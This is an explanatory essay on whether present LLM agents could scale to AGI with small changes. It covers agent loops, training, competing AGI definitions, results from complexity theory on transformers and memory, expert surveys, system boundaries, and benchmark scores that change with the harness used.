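# Whether current LLM agents could scale to AGI with small modifications, and what counts as a current agent system

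## What an LLM agent is made of, and what is meant by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further. An LLM agent combines an LLM with software that lets it act over many steps towards a goal, for instance by editing files or searching the web. Some researchers think such agents will become AGI with more scale and a few additions, while others think AGI needs a new kind of system. Part of the disagreement is about terms. "Current agents" can mean the network alone or the network plus everything around it, and published definitions of AGI differ widely in how much they require.

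### One task, step by step

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the agent handles a small request to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs its loop, manages its input and gives it tools and memory (many writers call it a scaffold). The harness builds a much longer prompt, which contains general instructions and a description of each available tool, including a shell for running commands, a planning tool and web search. The prompt also contains the rules of the sandbox, the restricted area in which shell commands run, followed by any standing instructions the user has saved, the name of the current folder and finally the request.

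Software converts this prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. Most current LLMs are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017 in which each position in a text uses information from the others through attention. A transformer produces its output one token at a time, and that output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

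In Bolin's example, the model first outputs some reasoning about the diagram and a tool call, which is structured text that names the shell and a command to print the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no further tool call, in this case a report that the diagram is in place. When the user replies that the diagram lacks the bike shed, a new turn begins, and its prompt includes everything that came before.

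The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so Codex sends every request in full, including anything the model needs from earlier steps. Bolin concedes that the total data sent over a conversation therefore grows with the square of its length. The computing needed to run the model grows only linearly as long as each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, because the servers can then reuse earlier computation.

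The context window limits all this. It is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn can exhaust it. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in once it passes a certain length. At first the user had to request compaction, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now does it automatically, and the stand-in includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Context windows have also grown. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 and offers in its coding agent, Claude Code, has a window of 1,000,000 tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

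Agents store information that must outlast the context window as notes in files or a database outside the model. The harness copies passages from these notes into the prompt when they seem relevant.

A survey of agent designs, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, puts the loop into mathematical form. The authors treat it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker who observes only part of the state of the world. At step t:

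Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ)

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ; θ)

Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ; θ)

In the README job, S is the state of the user's machine and O is the part of that state that reaches the agent, such as the text of one file. M is the agent's memory, which consists of the growing prompt and any stored notes. Z is the reasoning, A is the action (here a tool call) and E is the feedback from carrying it out. In Codex, the function μ, which updates the memory, appends to M except during compaction. The symbol θ stands for the weights. Apart from the fixed functions, it is the only quantity in the four lines without a time index, so anything the agent learns during the job is held in M. Adapting through the input while the weights stay unchanged is called in-context learning.

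Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare a bare model with an agent built on the same model, which shows how much the harness contributes. The bare model receives a short text and returns a short text. The agent's harness merges several streams of information into one input, adds dates and sources, then parses the model's output and executes the commands in it. With control of a keyboard and mouse, such an agent could in principle take any action open to a remote worker.

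Writers divide the parts of an agent differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which supplies tools and memory, and uses "agent" for these two plus the model. Bolin at one point uses "agent" for the harness alone. These are differences in labelling, but they are connected to a real dispute over which parts count as the system.

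### How training produces the model

The weights come out of several stages of training. In the first, developers give the network an enormous quantity of text and have it predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. A model fresh from this stage can continue almost any document, a README included. It has no settled tendency to do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, since lists of questions are common in text.

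Post-training, which is all training after text prediction, starts with human feedback. People write sample answers, and the model trains on those. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the LLM's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Arunkumar and colleagues note that the feedback can come from other models instead of people.

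The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times. A program checks the result or runs the tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to judge each answer, so developers can run this on a very large scale. Reid and colleagues credit this training with much of the competence of current agents. They think a competent agent needs a harness, but that a harness is far from sufficient because the model itself has to be able to plan many steps and use tools well.

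Agents are best at software because code either passes its tests or fails them and errors surface quickly, which provides a good training signal. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. A long-range plan may have no right answer to check against, and early mistakes compound in later steps.

Every training stage updates the same set of weights. The developer then normally freezes them, so the model that handled the README on Monday is unchanged on Tuesday.

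### What developers added between 2021 and 2026

These parts arrived over about five years. An addition can change the network's design, the training or the harness, and several of the best-known additions did not change the network's design.

- 2021, tool use. In December OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that could search the web through a text-only browser. The harness gained the browser. The training changed too, since the model learned from records of people browsing and from their preferences between answers. The network was that of GPT-3.
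- 2022, chat training. OpenAI applied human feedback to instructions of every kind, first in InstructGPT and then in ChatGPT, which it released in November. This was a change of training.
- 2022 and 2023, agent loops. ReAct, a method from researchers at Princeton and Google, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, with the result of each action fed back into the prompt. Auto-GPT, an open-source program of March 2023, put GPT-4 into a loop that generated its own subtasks and kept notes. Auto-GPT changed only the harness, and ReAct in its main form did the same.
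- 2024, reasoning models. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This was a change of training. OpenAI did not publish the design of the network, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for R1, its comparable model of January 2025, and R1 has the same network as DeepSeek's earlier V3.
- 2025, coding agents. Anthropic brought out Claude Code in February and OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April. The products are harnesses. The models inside them also had training in the use of tools. Codex gained automatic compaction within its first year, a change to the harness and to the service behind it.
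- 2026, coding agents in wide use. New models followed one another quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI announced on 17 November, went into the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at once, according to Mint's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled at the end of the year that in January people were not yet commonly using models to build entire applications, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported. How far the networks changed is not public.

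Networks have changed too. GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, and extending that to a million took work on attention. Many models now accept images. DeepSeek's V3, unlike GPT-3, uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token. The list supports only the narrower claim that turning a text predictor into something that could browse, converse and run in a loop did not require a new network design. Outsiders cannot check this for the newest commercial models, because the companies keep the designs secret.

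### Three definitions of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental skills ("versatility") and their depth ("proficiency"). To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists have developed from about a century of test results. This gives ten components, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The components are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

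GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but GPT-5's scores varied widely by domain. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as the name of someone met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using a plain average, because strength in one domain can hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores would be zero. The choice of average affects how far a system is measured to be from AGI, but not what counts as reaching it, because on either average a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every component.

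The second definition takes occupations as its yardstick. It comes from a survey of AI experts and practised forecasters in April and May 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be on sale. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks of the job. And running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The professionals are those of 2025, so people who get better at their jobs with the help of AI do not raise the bar. (A footnote to the same publication has a looser wording, in which the system beats top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That is a different test, with a higher human standard and no demand that every occupation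 pass.)

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). It is the least specific of the three definitions. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to their monetary value, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Physical work is also economically valuable, and this definition doesn't exclude it, while the other two do.

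Some imagined systems bring out how far the three come apart.

| Imagined system | Hendrycks and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks on all ten components, but no specialist knowledge | Meets it | Fails, since specialists do better | Probably fails |
| On sale, cheap and better than leading specialists at all desk work, but unable to store new memories | Fails, with 90% at best | Meets it | Depends on whether desk work is "most" work |
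| Full marks, and better than leading specialists at all desk work, at ten times the cost of human labour | Meets it | Fails on cost | Depends on whether desk work is "most" work |
| Better than people at most paid work of all kinds, but poor at law | Could go either way | Fails, since one occupation is enough | Meets it |

The system without memory may be less contrived than it looks. A lawyer who forgot every client overnight would not keep the job, but a harness with good notes might make up for much of the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they mask a weakness that is still there. Todd, by contrast, expects in *Do we already have AGI?* that a later model, GPT-5.4, would do better on their list in an agentic harness, "especially for memory". The same agent can thus get two different scores, depending on whether the notes count as part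 of the system being tested.

Real agents of late 2026 raise the same difficulty. AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, and OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, and 35% of those of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Success varied widely with the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the inference and serving software that runs finished models for users. These figures are very hard to reconcile with outperforming a researcher at the 90th percentile on nine tasks in ten, although they don't directly compare the agents with such a researcher, who also fails at some tasks. Falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail the Forecasting Research Institute's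 test.

A month earlier, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (both quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI had already given the term less weight in the principles it published that April (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing*). Brockman's remark is hard to confirm or refute under the Charter's wording, because no one has specified what "most" covers.

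## What the claim says: four readings, from possible in principle to likely soon

OpenAI's Charter leaves one important word undefined. The claim that current LLM agents could scale to AGI with small modifications leaves at least six things undefined. With its blanks showing, it reads:

*A system of class S, as it stood at date D, changed only by modifications in the set M and given resources R, reaches capability G by year T.*

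S could be bare language models, LLM agents or everything that developers build with machine learning. To specify S, a speaker has to set a system boundary, which determines which parts (model, harness, tools, training process, people) the claim is about. D is the date that fixes the meaning of "current", which covered Auto-GPT in 2023 and covers Codex in 2026. M could allow only more scale, or also new harness software, new kinds of training or changes to the network. Calling any of these small requires a criterion stated beforehand. R is computing power, data, money and human work. G is a definition of AGI, and T is a deadline.

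One complete version of the claim is that the agents companies sold in November 2026, made of a transformer LLM and a harness, will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI by 2035 with only more training of the existing kinds, better harness software, and all the computing that companies can afford. This version is specific enough to turn out false. A person might reasonably change their answer if the deadline were 2028 or the definition were OpenAI's.

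Published versions of the claim are rarely so complete. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, keeps a list of arguments titled *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. The group defines "current methods" as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and concedes that this definition is not precise. For example, reinforcement learning was decades old when OpenAI used it to train o1 to reason at length, but nobody had made it work so well on a language model before. It is unclear whether that counts as a qualitatively new idea.

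### Four meanings of "could"

The word "could" causes a separate confusion, because people use it in at least four senses.

- **In principle.** Some setting of the weights, prompts and harness, within what M allows, would have capability G. Nobody needs to know how to find that setting.
- **With unlimited resources.** The available training methods would find such a setting if developers had as much computing and data as they liked.
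- **With real resources.** Those methods would find it with the computing, data and money that will exist by year T.
- **First arrival.** The first AGI will in fact be a system of this kind, and it will exist by year T. When T is close, this is the claim that AGI is coming soon from present agents.

If S, D, M, G and T stay the same throughout, each sense implies the one before it, so anyone with consistent beliefs must hold that

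P(in principle) ≥ P(unlimited resources) ≥ P(real resources) ≥ P(first arrival).

A proof that such systems cannot reach AGI even in principle would therefore refute all four claims, but a proof that they can would leave the other three open. In much of the public argument, people switch from one claim to another, typically when a sceptic doubts that AGI will arrive this way and an enthusiast answers that nothing rules it out.

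*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, an essay posted online, has a good analogy for the gap between unlimited and real resources. It imagines investors heavily funding machines that sort lists by insertion sort, which takes each item in turn and inserts it in its correct place among those already sorted. Sceptics keep naming a list length that they say the machines will never manage, and they are wrong each time because insertion sort works on lists of any length. But its running time for a list of N items grows with N², while that of better methods grows with N log N. For a billion items in random order, insertion sort needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons and a better method about 3 × 10¹⁰. At a billion comparisons per second, insertion sort would take roughly eight years and the better method about half a minute.

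The essay suggests that LLMs may be inefficient in a similar way. A system can handle varied tasks by memorising facts and rules of thumb, which takes more capacity as the tasks become more varied, or by running a general learning procedure, which does not. Sceptics who make the strong claim that LLMs only memorise will keep wrongly predicting failure on particular tasks. The weaker claim, that LLMs memorise too much and learn too little from their input, is more believable and is compatible with success on every task anyone has named so far. This claim is about efficiency, so to test it researchers would have to measure how fast the resources needed for new abilities grow, which a list of solved tasks cannot show.

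A commenter under the essay objects that agents need only the first available method that exceeds human ability at a bearable price, even if it isn't the most efficient. The commenter adds that people are not very good at wholly new problems either, and mostly apply methods they learned from others. This is a fair point about real resources, because if G is human-level work, the relevant comparison is with the cost of human labour, and an inefficient method can still cost less.

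Even if current agents could reach AGI with real resources, another design might get there first. For example, current agents with a few additions might be able to reach AGI by 2040, while some other design might reach it in 2035. Someone who expects this believes that current agents could scale to AGI, but that AGI will first come from another design.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

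The most serious attempts to refute the in-principle claim come from computational complexity theory, which studies the resources that problems require. Researchers in this field compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output a 1 or a 0. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve under three restrictions. First, the gates compute only AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), though each gate may have any number of inputs. Second, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Third, the number of layers must be the same for problems of every length, so the circuit can perform many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

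A transformer likewise has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results and describe the basic proof, which constructs a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, including attention's averaging, which uses MAJORITY gates. It then joins the circuits of successive layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

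Tracking swapped cups is an example of what this rules out. Five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a long list of swaps, such as "first and fourth, second and third". A person can do this easily by updating the order in their head after each swap. There are only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton, a very simple machine with a fixed number of states, can do it too. Complexity theorists think that no TC⁰ circuit can do it for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in a single pass. A given network may handle twenty swaps or two hundred, but it would eventually fail as the list got longer.

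The limit on transformers depends on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than the larger classes in question, which popular accounts often omit. Almost everyone in the field expects the classes to differ. But Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is an open problem even whether TC⁰ equals PTIME, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input length.

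### What written steps add

Agents do not have to answer in a single pass. The model can write down intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. If f is the function that takes a text to its next token, then the process is

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means that the new token goes on the end. In the cup game, the model writes the new order after each swap. Every line depends only on the line before it and on one swap, which is easy for a single pass, and the text on the page holds the state that the network could not carry through its fixed number of layers.

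Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps on an input of length n, and they prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(t(n)² + n²).

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left bound means that t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and the right bound means that they cannot do much more than a Turing machine can in t² steps.

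The gain depends heavily on the number of steps. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little or nothing, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where so few would help. A number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any finite automaton, including the cup game. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. The proofs of what transformers can do assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered version of a standard component. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for so many steps would probably be impractical, so even this positive result bears more on the claim about unlimited resources than on the one about real resources.

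### What memory adds

A fixed context window imposes another limit. A deterministic model that reads at most N tokens has only finitely many possible inputs, so however large the model is, it is formally equivalent to a finite automaton. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an external memory removes this limit without any change to the weights.

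Schuurmans built a very small agent from Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google LLM, and an external memory that stores values under names. On each cycle, a short program takes the next prompt from the memory, inserts any stored values the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. The program then searches the output for assignments such as `i+=1` and carries them out in the memory. One of these assignments determines the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make the system imitate U₁₅,₂, a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. This machine is universal, meaning it can run any program that is suitably encoded on its tape. Checking the model's output for every combination of state and symbol, of which there are at most thirty, is enough to confirm that the imitation is exact.

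One objection is that the short program does part of the computation. Schuurmans restricted it to pattern matching that a finite automaton could do, so that it would not be universal by itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) still accepts that these outside parsers weaken the result, and removes them. In its version, the model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) reads a few symbols at the front of a long string and appends its output to the end, and the reading window moves forward by one symbol. The string thus works as a queue that can hold any amount of information. With a single system prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to imitate U₁₅,₂. Something still has to store the string and move the window. LLMs do not normally generate text this way when their input exceeds the window, and the paper acknowledges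 that the procedure "might seem peculiar".

### Why a limit on the network is not a limit on the agent

These results show that an agent built on an LLM is not limited to the fixed amount of computation the LLM does per token. That limit applies to f, one pass through the network, while an agent applies f thousands of times and keeps results in between. So although some problems do require more computation than an LLM does per token, it does not follow, as a popular argument concludes, that an agent cannot solve them. People build machines that multiply long numbers out of logic gates, even though no single gate can do it. A theorem that limited the agent would have to cover the loop and the memory as well, and the theorems that do cover them are the permissive ones just described.

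The computability results therefore don't refute the in-principle claim, at least if AGI is computable. But the claim is weak, because it also holds for a home computer from 1982 with unlimited extra memory. That computer is universal too, so given enough time it could run any program that would amount to an AGI. Nobody concludes that home computers were a small modification away from AGI, since the whole difficulty is finding the program.

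The same is true of transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them, and people wrote the prompts used in both universality papers. None of this shows that training a model to lower a loss on text, or rewarding it for correct answers, will produce such weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate the formal results to the behaviour of trained models. Imitating a Turing machine also requires every step to be right. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. Real agents can check and repair their work, which helps, but experiments are needed to find out how well they do so.

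### A proof that learning cannot work?

Another line of attack concerns learning itself. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that no one can produce human-like cognition by machine learning in a feasible amount of time. They make the task look easy. An imaginary engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and may draw error-free samples of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that beats chance by some non-negligible margin ε:

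P[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes n symbols to describe, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would count as human-like in s. This requires far less than AGI.

The proof is by reduction, meaning it shows that a solution to this problem would also solve one that is known to be hard. In the hard problem, one is given samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and promised that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient method can do this in general. If the engineer had an efficient method for her own task, she could give it the labelled samples as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If it beat chance, a short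 program that predicts every label exists, and otherwise none does. This would solve the hard problem efficiently, so if the conjecture is true, she can't have such a method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) disputes one assumption of the proof. The reduction works only if the engineer's method must succeed on *any* distribution of situations and behaviours, including the disguised samples from the hard problem. The engineer's actual task involves only the distribution that humans produce, which may have plenty of structure for a learner to exploit. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to say what that structure is. They would also have to account for each learning system's inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than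 others and may happen to suit human data.

The objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. If images and labels can follow any distribution, the same reduction would imply that machines cannot feasibly learn to recognise handwritten digits, which they learned to do decades ago. Human cognition might still be infeasible to learn from data, but the theorem does not establish that.

Even a sound version of the theorem would matter less to the dispute over LLM agents than its supporters and critics tend to assume. Intractable problems can be solved with unlimited time, so the theorem would count against only the real-resources and first-arrival claims. It also covers every method that learns from such data, so it would count as much against a new learning-based paradigm as against scaling the present one.

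### What 76% of the respondents doubted

Because the formal results rule out so little, people who doubt that present systems will reach AGI often cite researchers' opinions instead. They usually cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research.

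According to the report, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI would succeed. This is how that wording fills the blanks:

| Blank | What the wording gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| S, the system | "current AI approaches" | Bare LLMs, agents with tools, or all of machine learning |
| D, the date | "current", so early 2025 at the latest | Whether reasoning models, then a few months old, were included |
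| M, the changes | "scaling up" | Whether more reinforcement learning or a better memory counts as scaling |
| R, the resources | Nothing | Whatever money can buy, or no limit |
| G, the capability | "AGI" | Which definition |
| T, the deadline | Nothing | Ten years, or ever |

The entry for M matters most. "Scaling up" most naturally means more of the same, with no modifications. A researcher who thinks present agents need one modest addition, such as a way to keep learning after training, could answer "very unlikely" and still believe that current agents will reach AGI with small modifications. The 76% could include any number of such researchers, so it is not a count of those who think AGI needs a new paradigm.

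The four senses of "could" make the survey answers even harder to interpret. Few respondents can have been thinking of bare possibility in principle, since the answers are degrees of likelihood. But two respondents could tick the same box for different reasons. One who thought that data would run out was denying the claim about real resources, while one who expected another approach to overtake LLMs was denying only that LLMs would get there first.

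Respondents could choose which themes to answer, so the figure of 76% may describe the views of far fewer than 475 people. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, where the report warns of self-selection bias. Some respondents may have had in mind a need for symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit symbols by rules. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that reaching human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. But an agent that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic technique, so even these respondents might disagree about whether a coding agent already has what they were asking for.

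The survey is still evidence that in early 2025 most of the AI researchers who answered did not expect plain scaling to be enough. But it is old for this field, and the researchers answered before coding agents came into wide use.

### Carlini's wide error bars

In the same month, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher about to join Anthropic, argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that confidence in either direction was a mistake. He would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most, or perhaps all, economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better in five years. He expects something in between.

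Carlini responds to people who are sure LLMs have a limit by comparing them with attempts to reach the moon by tower or hot-air balloon. Physics explains why those attempts must fail. No comparable law is known for LLMs, only a series of confident predictions about what they would never do. Carlini himself once thought that training on next-token prediction would never produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs. He asks sceptics to name in advance a capability that would change their minds. His reply to the argument from bounded computation relies on much the same point as the theorems, that models can spend many tokens on one problem. He adds that a computer's memory is also finite, which makes no practical difference.

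Carlini is just as wary of the enthusiasts. He argues that anyone who claims a machine can do everything a human can has to show it, and that technologies that scale across many orders of magnitude usually run into unforeseen problems. His example is NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and about fourfold in the next four. Anyone extending that trend would have expected bases on the moon, but the share halved within five years and never recovered. Language models have also improved largely through spending. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later cost tens of millions. Carlini believes that some fundamental obstacle will appear, but admits that he has "no earthly idea" what it will be.

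Most of the obstacles Carlini lists are shortages of data, computing or funding, so they belong under R. If progress stopped because investors lost patience, the claim about real resources would be false for that deadline, but the claim about unlimited resources would be unaffected, and we still wouldn't know whether LLM agents are the wrong kind of system. Only a limit in the models themselves, which he also considers possible, would be evidence on that question.

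Carlini's error bars are so wide that his position is hard to prove wrong, but he does say what should change it. He would doubt rapid progress if a year or two passed without a demonstration that one generation of models can help to train the next. DeepSeek's R1, which he discusses, was already close to such a demonstration, since it learned from its predecessor's successful attempts at hard problems. He cites GPT-4.5 as a possible sign of a plateau because it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks despite its cost. But GPT-5, released five months after his essay, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-part test from Hendrycks and colleagues. This counts against a plateau that began in early 2025, though not against a later one. Carlini's window of three to five years runs from March 2028 to March 2030.

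## Where an agent system begins and ends

Carlini's forecast is about language models, so its accuracy may depend on whether a language model with a shell, a notes file and a company's engineers behind it still counts as one. People who argue about "current agents" draw the system boundary in at least four places, which the README job can illustrate.

- The trained model alone, meaning the weights and the code that computes with them. Asked for a diagram, it outputs a command that it cannot run.
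- The model and its harness. This is an LLM agent, and it gets the diagram drawn. After the job it keeps whatever the harness has stored, and nothing else.
- The model, the harness and the process that keeps retraining the model. OpenAI's next release may handle READMEs better because OpenAI trained it on more jobs of that kind. A system drawn this widely can gain lasting skills, though it takes weeks or months.
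- All of these with the people who write task-specific instructions. A user might save a file that explains how this project draws its diagrams, or a researcher might write a prompt for one benchmark.

Each system contains the one before it. If the model alone can do a task, the wider systems can too, provided they can leave their extra parts unused. If the widest system fails, so do all the others. But we can't infer much about the agent from the bare model's failure, or about the model from success with prompts that an expert wrote for the task.

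The third boundary is hard to draw exactly because people run the training. A developer's existing procedures, such as reinforcement learning on a growing set of tasks, clearly fall inside it. If the boundary also includes the researchers who invent new procedures, the system is more or less the AI industry, and the claim that it will produce AGI is no longer much of a claim about LLMs.

### A dispute about the whole architecture

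In 2025 two researchers, Tsvi and Abram, debated in writing how soon AGI would come. Abram gave about a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi gave less than a 4% chance that AI companies' current lines of work would produce it by then. Abram's evidence included two changes in how companies train models, to chat training in 2022 and to reasoning models in 2024. He took them as a sign that companies would change methods again when the current ones were no longer enough.

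Tsvi thinks general intelligence needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet. He expected the reply that a large enough network must contain some circuit with the missing abilities, and rejected it: "We're talking about the total Architecture of current AIs". He meant the circuits that current methods can reach, not the best circuit that could exist.

In the discussion that followed, a reader attributed most failures of LLMs to their weights being frozen after training and their lack of long-term memory. Tsvi answered that he was addressing the whole architecture, not only the performance of trained LLMs. He had written in an earlier essay, which Abram quotes, that even an LLM that developers kept training with current methods would not pick up new analogies and concepts as quickly as people do.

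The reader was describing an agent with frozen weights, while Tsvi was describing the agent together with its training process. Both could be right. Adding a good memory might fix much of what the reader complained about without answering Tsvi's objection. Abram concedes that a model's ability to learn is quite limited after training. So he and Tsvi disagree more about what further rounds of training can achieve than about trained models, and a benchmark score for a frozen agent can't settle that by itself.

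### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A benchmark score also applies to a system with a particular boundary, even when people quote the score without stating that boundary. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that sets tests for AI. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Scores run from 0 to 100%. Each cleared level earns credit based on how many actions the player took compared with a human baseline, and later levels count for more.

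On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unpublished games with one harness, called Standard, and 99.9% on the same games with another, called Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers asked the model to do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
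|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. With effort at its maximum in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points.

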